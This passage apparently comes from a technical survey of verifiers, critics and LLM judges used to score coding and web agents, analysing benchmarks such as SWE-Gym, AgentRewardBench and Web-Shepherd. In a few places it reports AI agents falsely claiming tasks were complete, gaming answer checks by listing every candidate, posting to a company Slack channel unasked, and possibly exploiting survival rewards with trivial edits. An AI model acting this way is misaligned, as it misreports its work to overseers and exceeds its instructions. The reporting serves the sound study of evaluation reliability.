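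A task can be kept by adding the missing requirement to the issue. For example, a test for Moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, required an exact error message. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence giving the message, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from none. But only 184 of their 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks. For a verifier, this method also requires new trajectories, because the old ones were generated from the original issue.

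Changing the tests avoids that drawback, because researchers can rerun the patches they already have and correct the labels. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which Aggarwal and Hu describe, revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. But loosening a test can let wrong patches through, and added tests can reject correct ones, as happened on 53 tasks in SWE-ABS. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by keeping a new test only if it accepted the human fix and every passing patch they had not confirmed as wrong.

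They also released 484 wrong patches that pass SWE-Gym's tests, along with the scripts that expose the errors, and proposed using the patches to evaluate verifiers. Rejecting these patches would then raise a verifier's score instead of lowering it.

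## The OpenHands critic: labels from code that developers kept

Most coding work outside benchmarks has no hidden tests. A developer asks an agent for a change, corrects it, perhaps asks for something else, and then merges some version of the code or drops it. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a critic trained mainly on about 152,000 records of such work. It learns from what developers did with the code, whereas the critic All Hands AI released in 2025 learned from test results. The new critic predicts what developers did only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.69. It improves selection on SWE-bench Verified by about 4.7 points, although much of that gain may come from telling two agents apart.

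### From a pull request to a label

One conversation with an agent can contain several requests, so the researchers cut it into *segments*. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. There are two ways to label a segment.

The *merge label* is 1 if the project merged the pull request that contains the segment's code. All segments that contributed to the same pull request get the same label.

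*Code survival* is the fraction of a segment's changes that remain in the merged version. The researchers list every line that the segment's commits add or remove, and check which of these changes also appear in the pull request's final diff, which compares the project before and after the merge:

survival = Σ |L(c) ∩ M| / Σ |L(c)|.

Both sums run over the segment's commits c. L(c) is the set of line changes in commit c, and M is the set of line changes in the final diff.

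Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a crash in `parse_date` on blank input. In the first segment, the agent adds two lines to the function and eight lines of tests, but its check only handles empty text. The user points out that spaces still cause a crash. In the second segment, the agent deletes the faulty check, writes a correct one and adds three more lines of tests. The project then merges the result.

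Nine of the first segment's ten changes are in the final diff, so its survival is 0.90. The second segment made five changes, one of which deleted the faulty check. That line was never in the original project, so its deletion does not appear in the final diff, and the second segment's survival is 4/5, or 0.80. The incomplete fix therefore has higher survival than the correction, and the merge label is 1 for both. Comparing commits with the final diff would lower the survival of any segment that removes code an earlier segment added.

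Survival in this sense is measured only up to the merge. Other studies, including *Will It Survive?* (2026), follow the code after the merge, and they disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to measurement. When each line was treated as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. Only 3 found this after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to be changed or kept together.

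Only about 6% of the OpenHands segments have a merge label, and 4% have a survival score. To compute survival, the researchers needed proof that a segment created a particular commit, such as the message the version control system prints when it saves one. They left a segment unlabelled if the evidence was ambiguous.

The merge label is also noisy. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found clear agent failures in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or commits. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 600 rejections. Reviewers had abandoned 38%, and 22% were rejected for problems with the code.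 The merge label therefore marks many reasonable trajectories as failures in a critic's training data.

### Behavioural features as extra supervision

Few segments had outcomes to learn from, so the researchers also had a language model annotate every segment on 24 features, which they call Critic Rubrics. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as a complaint or a request to undo the work, and two cover infrastructure faults.

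The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an added layer that predicts the features and the outcome together. Every segment trains the feature predictions, and the few with an outcome also train the success score. The training data also included 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories. The critic reads up to 64,000 tokens and drops the oldest text if a segment is longer. More than a tenth of the real segments exceed this limit, and in those the critic may not see the user's request.

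The features would be most useful if they predicted success in real work. They do so on the benchmarks, but hardly at all elsewhere. This table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between segments with a feature and segments without it:

| Feature | Real use | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 | −21 |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21 | −14 |
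| Misunderstood intention | −5 | −25 | −16 |
| Repeated failed action | +6 | −20 | −19 |
| User asks to remove or revert work | −13 | | |

In real use, the strongest warning sign is the user's reaction, which is unavailable to a critic that scores the work before the user replies. The agent's own mistakes may matter less because users correct them in later segments, and the finished pull request still gets merged. Agents may also make more mistakes on the long, difficult tasks that users care most about finishing.

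The critic predicts the annotating model's labels with an average AUC of 0.78 on held-out segments. It is best at detecting repeated failed actions (0.94) and poor at detecting misused tools (0.66). No human checked these labels, so the figures measure only agreement with the annotating model.

The trained critic is also much faster than the annotator, OpenAI's o3. In a test on ten segments, o3 took an average of 17 seconds per segment and the critic took 1.1. This speed matters for a tool that runs while a developer waits, but it doesn't show which model judges success better.

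### Is survival the better label?

The researchers trained several versions of the critic. A survival score is a fraction, and they tried three ways of learning from it: counting a segment as a success only if every line survived ("all lines" below), counting it as a success if at least half did, and predicting the fraction itself. The second column of the table gives each critic's AUC on the kind of real-world label it was trained to predict. The last two columns give results on SWE-bench Verified, with best@8 measured on the 148 tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed.

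| Training labels | AUC, real use | AUC, SWE-bench | best@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym tests only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and features | 0.58 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Survival (all lines) and features | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% |
| Survival (half) and features | 0.54 | 0.66 | 72.1% |
| Survival (fraction) and features | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6% |
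| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

OpenHands concludes from the AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58 that survival is a stronger training signal than merging, but the comparison can't establish this because the two critics predict different labels. A label can be easy to predict and still measure success poorly. For example, if the label were "the agent changed fewer than ten lines", a critic could reach an AUC of nearly 1 by counting lines.

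The gap also depends on which versions are compared. Without the features, the survival and merge critics have nearly equal AUCs, at 0.65 and 0.64. Adding the features lowered the merge critic's AUC and raised the survival critic's in only one of three versions. The headline figures therefore compare the best of three survival critics with a single merge critic.

Both critics can be compared on SWE-bench's tests, though passing those tests isn't what matters to users. With the features, the survival critic leads the merge critic by 1.7 points at best@8, or two or three of the 148 tasks, while the merge critic has a slightly higher AUC. Without the features, the survival critic leads by 6.5 points, or about ten tasks. This larger lead is the best evidence for the survival labels, but nobody would choose to use the critics without the features.

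The researchers give two main reasons for preferring survival to merge labels. The first is that the surviving fraction can reflect partial success, which a merge label cannot. Their own results count against this, since the version that predicts the fraction did worst and the best version discards it. The second reason is more convincing. Each segment gets its own label, which matters most in long conversations, where one bad segment can sit among several good ones. But survival also falls when a developer renames a variable in correct code, and under the "all lines" rule that change turns a success into a failure.

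A fairer experiment would score both critics against both labels, using only the segments that have both. If the survival critic also predicted merges better, the case for it would be strong.

Even the best critic makes many errors on real outcomes. About 54% of the 1,083 test segments count as successes by the survival label. The critic accepts 87% of these, but only 60% of all the segments it accepts are successes, which implies that it also accepts about two thirds of the failures. Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, describe the critic's accuracy on production data as high, but an AUC of 0.69 is modest.

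The result for the critic trained only on SWE-Gym is hard to interpret. The researchers take it as evidence that passing tests and satisfying users are different things, and METR's finding that maintainers would refuse about half of the passing patches supports this. But the critic also selected worse than chance on SWE-bench, which scores patches by whether they pass tests. It was trained on only 4,238 trajectories, and Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 could make selection worse. The critic may therefore have been weak regardless of its labels. Critics trained on more benchmark data do select well on SWE-bench.

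### Choosing between two agents

For the selection test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands scaffold. The 15.9-point gain applies only to the 148 tasks with mixed outcomes. On the other 352, the eight attempts either all passed or all failed, so no verifier could make a difference. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is 15.9 × 148/500, or 4.7 points, from about 73% to 78%. The critic closes 38% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one.

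The gains are much smaller when the critic chooses among one agent's attempts. These are the differences from a random choice, in percentage points, on tasks with mixed outcomes:

| Training labels | Sonnet 4.5, 4 attempts | Opus 4.5, 4 attempts | Both, 8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym tests only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival (all lines) and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
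| Survival (half) and features | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival (fraction) and features | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The researchers conclude that the features make a critic more robust, because the survival critic without them did well on Sonnet's attempts but worse than chance on Opus's. The "all lines" version with features is the only one with clear gains on both, but the gains are at most six tasks for Sonnet and four for Opus.

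The same critic already gained 14.8 points with only four attempts drawn from both agents, so having twice as many attempts doesn't explain the jump to 15.9 points. Most of the improvement comes from choosing between the agents. Some of that gain could come from correctly scoring one agent's successful attempt above the other's failed one. But a critic that had merely learned to give Opus's style higher scores would also do well, because Opus is the stronger model. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports 76.6% for Opus and 72.8% for Sonnet in this scaffold. On those figures, always submitting an Opus attempt would beat a random choice by 1.9 points over the whole benchmark, or 6.4 points on the mixed tasks.

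The effect may have been larger than that. The two worst critics were trained differently, yet both scored exactly 45.6%, which would happen if both always picked an attempt by the same agent, presumably Sonnet. Opus's average on these tasks would then be about 70%, close to the 72% to 74% that the best three critics achieved. Judging the attempts themselves would have added only two to four points on the mixed tasks, which fits the small gains within each agent. This is a guess from the totals, and it requires a gap of about seven points between the agents over the whole benchmark, instead of 3.8. Counting how often each critic picked each agent would show whether it is right.

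### Stopping early

Choosing among eight attempts always requires running all eight. Early stopping submits the first attempt that scores above a threshold, so it usually requires fewer. With a threshold of 0.5 and a maximum of eight attempts, early stopping with the best critic took 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random choice by 17.7 points on the mixed tasks.

OpenHands describes this as using 83% fewer attempts, which is correct relative to always making eight. But submitting the first attempt has the same success rate as choosing randomly among eight, so the random baseline needs only one attempt. Early stopping uses 35% more attempts than that, which is still a very small increase for the improvement, if the improvement is real.

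The low average also shows that the critic is lenient. On these tasks, about 58% of attempts succeed, so a perfect verifier would need at least 1.6 attempts on average to find a successful one. The critic stops sooner because it accepts some failures, and about a quarter of its final submissions are wrong.

The results for the critic trained only on SWE-Gym cast doubt on the measurement. This critic also gained 12.9 points from early stopping, although its highest-scoring attempt succeeded far less often than a random one. These results could both be true only if the attempts that just passed its threshold were mostly good and its highest scores went mostly to failures. It needed 5.12 attempts on average, so many of its scores were below 0.5.

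Wang and Smith describe a similar use in the OpenHands product. The critic scores a run while the agent is working, and a low score can stop the run or make the agent try again before a person sees the code. A separate reviewing agent then reads each pull request, and another runs the software to test it. In an example from the documentation, which OpenHands labels experimental, the agent tries again if the score is below 0.7, for up to three rounds.

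### Choosing data for training

The researchers also used the critic to filter training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on three sets of 3,673 real segments each and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training segments | Tasks solved | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
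| All lines survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The model trained on the critic's selection solved six more tasks than the original model, which could easily be chance. Training on segments whose code had actually survived raised the gain to 19 tasks. This result supports survival as a label more directly than the AUC comparison does, because it shows that code kept by developers comes from trajectories worth imitating. It also suggests that the critic's predictions lose much of what makes the label useful. The critic had a far larger pool to choose from, and its very top scores may have gone disproportionately to easy requests or to trajectories that it overrates.

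Code survival can also serve as a reward without a critic. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on live use. In one comparison with users, an updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor warns that a model trained this way can exploit any flaw in how signals are collected and turned into rewards. For instance, a model rewarded for survival could score well by making only small, safe edits that nobody has a reason to change.

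## AgentRewardBench: rule-based checks and prompted judges against expert labels

Most web benchmarks, like WebArena, check each task with its own rule for the answer, the final page or the state of the site. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues compared these rules and 12 prompted judges with the verdicts of human experts. The rules missed nearly half the successes. The judges found most of them, but about a third of the trajectories they accepted were failures.

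### The expert labels

The benchmark has 1,302 trajectories from agents driven by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their tasks come from five benchmarks:

- WebArena
- VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images
- AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web for information
- WorkArena and WorkArena++, which use the business software ServiceNow

Lù and colleagues used 196 of the trajectories to develop their judges and the other 1,106 to test them. In the test set, success rates based on the experts' labels ranged from 17.0% for Llama to 33.0% for Claude, according to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a reanalysis of the data.

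For each trajectory, an expert recorded whether the agent completed the task, whether it caused side effects (such as changing a setting the task didn't mention), and whether it got stuck repeating itself. A second expert labelled some of the same trajectories, and the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

Two people who each independently mislabel 6% of trajectories would agree on about 89% of them. If a quarter of trajectories truly succeed and the labels are wrong for 6% of successes and 6% of failures, a perfect judge would score only 94% precision and 84% recall. So some of the errors counted below are probably mistakes in the expert labels.

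### What the rules get wrong

The rules rejected about 44% of the successful trajectories (55.9% recall), and about 16% of the trajectories they accepted were failures (83.8% precision).

One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The reference answer is "Acadia National Park". Here is how two of WebArena's matching rules would treat three possible answers:

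| Answer | Correct? | `exact_match` | `must_include` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acadia National Park | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| It is either Acadia National Park or Baxter State Park. | No | Rejects | Accepts |

A check that searches for the reference answer anywhere in the agent's response accepts full sentences, but an agent can also pass it by listing every candidate on the page. *TimeWarp* (2026), a web benchmark, guards against a related error, in which a reference of "10" matches an answer of "100".

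WebArena's third option, asking a language model whether the answers mean the same, can also accept wrong answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task about walking from MIT to Harvard and then driving to the airport, for which the correct total is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the language model accepted it.

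Rules that check pages can also accept failed trajectories. If a task asks for data and the rule checks only the final URL, an agent that opens the right page but never reads the data will pass.

Rule-based checks still miss some successes by stronger agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, people reviewed every GPT-5.5 run that the rules rejected, across four setups with 165 tasks each, and found 47 missed successes. In one setup, correcting these errors raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 57. In another case, the agent had worked out a driving time by its fourth step but failed because its final action was in an invalid format.

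These results imply that the rules accepted 75% to 85% of successful runs, well above the 55.9% in AgentRewardBench. The reviewers didn't check accepted runs, so that range is too high if any were wrongly accepted. The tasks and agents also differ, and the 55.9% covers all five benchmarks.

### Repairing WebArena's rules

*WebArena Verified* replaces free-text answers with a structured form. The agent must report what it did (retrieved data, changed something or only navigated), whether it succeeded, and what data it found. The evaluator converts values to a standard format, so "Jan" and "January" match. It also reads a log of the browser's network requests to check what the agent did on the site. An agent that reaches the right page but reports only navigation now fails a retrieval task.

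The repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent tested in *WebArena Verified*. The approach takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but agents have to follow the new format. It still needs a reference answer for every task, so it can't score agents' work on ordinary users' requests.

*Surfer 2* (2025) keeps free-text answers and has five GPT-4.1 judges compare each one with the reference, then takes a majority vote. This should help with both kinds of matching error. WebArena uses the more permissive `must_include` check in 176 tasks and `exact_match` in 45. Voting reduces random errors, but it would not have rejected the 53-minute journey if most of the judges had made the same mistake.

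### The prompted judges of 2025

A prompted judge can assess tasks that have no rule-based check. Lù and colleagues gave their judges the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page. They supplied the page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, links and other elements.

| Judge | Precision, text | Recall, text | Precision, screenshot | Recall, screenshot |
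| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64.3% | 89.8% | 64.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| WebArena-style rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | | |

No judge reached 70% precision. Every model found fewer successes with screenshots than with text, but precision changed little except for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini performed worse with both inputs than with screenshots alone, which suggests that the extra material distracted it.

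The most worrying error is accepting the agent's own account. An agent may write that it has submitted a form when the page shows it hasn't, and the judge repeats the claim. Judges also missed details of the instructions, misread what an action did, or failed to notice that the agent's description didn't match the screen. R2E-Gym's trained reading model may have had a similar weakness with confident comments from coding agents.

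More capable agents also write false reports. In the WebArena-Lite audit, GPT-5.5 kept notes on its progress, and in 7 of 102 failed runs it wrote that the task was 100% complete. The reviewers used the notes to find evidence but never counted them as evidence.

A judge that sees too little of the trajectory cannot check such claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this by inserting single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Some faults, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

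When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It still caught only 9 of 50 replies containing an invented promise. The simulated runs are much simpler than real web trajectories, so the perfect score on these faults is unlikely to carry over.

### Newer judges are stricter

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current models on 292 AgentRewardBench trajectories, using text only. The precision and recall figures imply that 92 of these were successes and 200 were failures, which gives the counts in the third column:

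| Judge | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 17 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 14 | 0.918 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 4 | 0.874 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 6 | 0.933 |

Precision is far higher than in 2025, but recall is lower. Much like the original rules, Opus 5.5 accepts few failures but misses nearly half of the successes. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the samples and prompts differ, but part of the improvement in precision seems to come from stricter judging. Opus also has the highest AUC of the four, so it ranks trajectories well, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 would recover some of the successes it rejects.

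All four models detect when an agent is stuck repeating the same actions, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 84% and 90%. For side effects, the best F1 score is only 34%. A side effect may be a single unwanted click in a long trajectory, and the final page may not show it.

Longer tasks are harder to judge. *AgentHorizon* (2026) measures judges' balanced accuracy on long computer-use tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. As a judge, GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when prompted directly and 80.9% when it worked as an agent inside Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7, also working as an agent, accepted a run in which the agent being judged had posted to a company-wide Slack channel without being asked. Other researchers have tried to improve on these results by training reward models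 for web agents or designing prompted judges more carefully.

### Why precision matters for training data

If a judge with 70% precision filters trajectories for fine-tuning, 30 of every 100 it keeps are failures, and the agent is trained to imitate them. Rejecting a successful trajectory does less harm, because the developer can usually replace it by running the agent again.

Take 1,000 trajectories, of which 250 succeed, and apply the 2025 results:

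| Filter | Successes kept | Failures kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 140 | 27 |
| GPT-4o judge, text | 208 | 90 |

Switching from the rules to the judge adds 68 successes and 63 failures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. Missed successes can also do harm, since they may follow a pattern. An exact-match filter would train the agent to give terse answers, and a judge that rejects anything complicated would leave mostly easy tasks.

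Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. In this example, the judge accepts 83% of successes and 12% of failures. If those rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 95% for an agent that succeeds three times in four, but only 43% for one that succeeds one time in ten. A developer training a weak agent would therefore get a higher share of failures among the trajectories the judge accepts as training data.

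*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found, however, that the GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on which agent produced them. All 15 evaluators in the analysis tended to accept a larger share of failures from more successful agents when the agents were compared on the same tasks. A stronger agent's failed attempts presumably look more like successes. The pattern could be partly accidental because there were only four agents, but it is a reason to recheck a judge whenever the agent improves.

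### A newer test on phones

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, ran a similar test on agents that operate Android phones. They collected 931 trajectories, 492 of them successful, across 68 apps. Two to four annotators labelled each trajectory, agreed on 88.4% of pairwise comparisons, and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across six judging methods and five models. A plain prompt with 48 screenshots sampled from the whole run was the most accurate method with three of the models, and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 90.8%, while an adapted version of the AgentRewardBench judge, which receives only the last screenshot, scored 82.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the adapted judge was slightly more accurate, so more screenshots do not always help.

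GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL also made opposite errors on the trajectories that at least four of five methods misjudged. GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes, often because the evidence appeared midway through the run and was no longer visible at the end. Qwen2.5-VL mostly accepted failures. It overlooked conditions in the request, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted partly finished work.

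Wang and colleagues then checked which measure predicts how useful a judge is. For ranking agents, F1 had a correlation of 0.90 with the quality of the ranking, but precision alone did not predict it. A judge that rejects too many successes can have high precision and still rank the agents wrongly.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent by reinforcement learning, using different sources of reward:

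| Source of reward | Judge accuracy | Judge precision | Agent's best success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

The rule-based checker had an advantage because it also scored the trained agents. But the phone benchmark's rules agreed with human labels much more often than the web rules did, so rule-based checks are not always weaker.

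Comparing GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL is useful because they were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. The agent trained with the more precise judge had a peak score 2.7 points higher, as expected from the argument about training data. By the end of training, though, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks. Prioritizing precision in training is therefore still supported more by the arithmetic than by this experiment.

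## Trained reward models for web agents: WebRL, WebJudge-7B and Web-Shepherd

A large prompted judge is expensive to run on every attempt in a training run, or on every action an agent considers. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) estimates that searching for good actions with GPT-4o across all of WebArena costs about $14,000. A small trained model can do this for much less, but most websites have nothing like hidden tests to supply its labels, so developers have to get them from another judge or from people.

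### Labels from another judge

WebRL, a 2024 method for training web agents by reinforcement learning, took its reward from a small outcome model. The model read the task, the agent's actions and the final page, then answered yes or no. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) lists it among the early reward models for web agents.

*OpenWebRL* (2026) uses a similar reward. An attempt earns a positive reward if it follows the required format and GPT-4.1 judges it successful. It earns a negative reward if repeated format errors end the run, and zero otherwise. To cut the cost, the researchers used *distillation*, training a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4.1 on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled.

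Distillation works on any task the larger model can judge, but the small model will also learn the larger model's systematic errors, just as it would learn errors in labels from flawed tests. If the larger model accepts 12% of failed trajectories because the agents falsely reported success, a perfect copy will accept the same 12%. The two models will agree 100% of the time, so a distilled judge has to be compared with human judgments to reveal such errors.

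### WebJudge-7B

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, made that comparison. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each attempt by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built a prompted judge, WebJudge, which works in three stages:

1. It lists the key requirements in the task, such as a price limit.
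2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 3.
3. It reads the requirements, the selected screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, because agents often report things they haven't done. The second stage takes a lot of compute, since it calls the model once per screenshot and some attempts have more than 100 screenshots.

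WebJudge-7B replaces only that second stage. It is Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on screenshot descriptions and scores produced by four larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A large model still lists the requirements and gives the verdict, so WebJudge-7B is not a complete verifier, but it reduces the calls to the large model to two per attempt.

These are the averages over the six agents. The last two columns follow from the published agreement and success rates:

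| Version | Agreement with people | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 83.6% | 89% | 20% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 85.7% | 77% | 9% |
| WebJudge-7B | 87.0% | 78% | 8% |

For example, WebJudge-7B misjudges 13.0% of attempts, and its estimated success rate is 3.9 percentage points too low. It must therefore mark about 8.5% of all attempts as failures when they succeeded, and about 4.5% as successes when they failed.

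WebJudge-7B agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4o, one of its teacher models, did. Its training data came from three of the six agents. It beat the o4-mini version by 0.8 points on those three and by 1.9 points on the other three, so its lead doesn't depend on having trained on the agent. But it accepted as successes about 15% of the failures by OpenAI's Operator, the most successful agent, a higher rate than for any of the other five. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found the same tendency in other judges.

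Prompted judges have since caught up. In *StructAgent* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter open model with WebJudge-style prompts agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts (86%). *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that a judge combining Claude 4.5 Sonnet with rules and a record of the browser's requests reached 97.0% agreement on three of the original six agents. WebJudge-7B scored 87.2% on the same three. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the request record is also better evidence, because it can confirm that the site applied a filter when a screenshot leaves that unclear.

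### Web-Shepherd's training data

All of these judges score finished attempts. That is often too late on a live website, where an agent cannot, for example, book eight flights and keep the best one. Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd to score each action before the agent takes it, which allows the same one-step lookahead that Nebius used for coding agents.

Annotators wrote tasks for 50 websites and completed the tasks themselves. A review discarded 15% of the data, leaving 851 tasks with 9,473 expert actions. Several models then proposed other actions at the same steps. Rules removed alternatives that looked equally good, such as clicking a search box instead of typing in it directly. This left 30,960 rejected actions to pair with the expert actions. The paper describes the collection as 40,000 preference pairs, but there are about 31,000, and the larger figure seems to be the total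 number of actions.

These labels don't depend on a judge, but they assume that every remaining alternative is worse than the expert's choice. Peng and colleagues checked 100 pairs that a later project took from this collection, and in 30 of them the rejected action was valid. When both actions are valid, even a perfect judge would pick the expert's only about half the time. If 30% of pairs are like this, it would match about 85% of the labels.

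### From a checklist to a reward

For each training task, GPT-4o wrote a checklist based on the instruction and the expert's actions. The items are broad subgoals, such as filtering the results, so that different sequences of actions can satisfy them. Web-Shepherd learned to write such a checklist for a new task and then assess a proposed action against it. Given the page, the history, the action and the agent's reason for it, the model writes a short assessment and labels each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

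As with SWE-Gym's verifier, the score comes from the probabilities of these labels. For a checklist of L items,

reward = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)].

Web-Shepherd writes five assessments and averages their rewards.

Take an invented task in which the agent must add the cheapest wireless headphones with at least four stars to a shopping cart. The agent searches for headphones, filters them by rating and sorts them by price. On the first step, suppose the model gives "find wireless headphones" a 0.70 probability of "Yes" and 0.20 of "In Progress". The item's score is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.80. The full set of scores might be:

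| Checklist item | Step 1: search | Step 2: filter | Step 3: sort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find wireless headphones | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Show only those with four stars or more | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Sort by price, lowest first | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Add the cheapest to the cart | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| *Reward* | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At the third step, the agent might also consider adding the first product on the unsorted page. If the four items then score 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.65, the reward is 0.65, and the agent sorts the list instead.

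The 8-billion-parameter version ranked the expert's action first at every step on 15% of benchmark tasks when it used only the labels from one assessment, and on 64% when it used probabilities averaged over five assessments. Labels alone probably leave many candidates tied.

### Ranking actions

Kim and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, WebRewardBench. It has 69 steps from WebArena and 707 from Mind2Web, a set of human demonstrations on real websites, and these 776 steps come from 220 tasks. At each step the model ranks the expert's action against four rejected ones. There are three measures:

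- *Mean reciprocal rank* is the average of 1/rank for the expert's action, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5.
- *Step accuracy* is the share of steps on which the expert's action ranks first.
- *Trajectory accuracy* is the share of tasks on which it ranks first at every step.

A random order would give a mean reciprocal rank of 46% and a step accuracy of 20%. These are the results on the WebArena steps, using text only. The models with a checklist all received the same reference checklist:

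| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 34.4% | 5.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, checklist | 60.0% | 39.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 59.2% | 37.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, checklist | 69.7% | 53.6% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checklist | 55.2% | 37.7% | 5% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 91.1% | 85.5% | 60% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 97.8% | 95.7% | 85% |

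Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance. It was one of three models that supplied the rejected actions, so it may have been biased toward the kind of action it would propose itself, which would make the benchmark unfair to it.

The WebArena part covers only 20 tasks, averaging about 3.5 steps each, so 85% means 17 tasks. If step accuracy stayed the same and errors were independent, Web-Shepherd would get every step right on about 64% of ten-step tasks.

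Real tasks have no reference checklist. When the 8B model wrote its own checklists, its step accuracy on WebArena barely changed, at 94.2%. On Mind2Web tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website, step accuracy fell from 85.9% to 76.7%, and trajectory accuracy from 61.2% to 43.8%. Some of the generated items described pages or filters that did not exist.

### Guiding an agent

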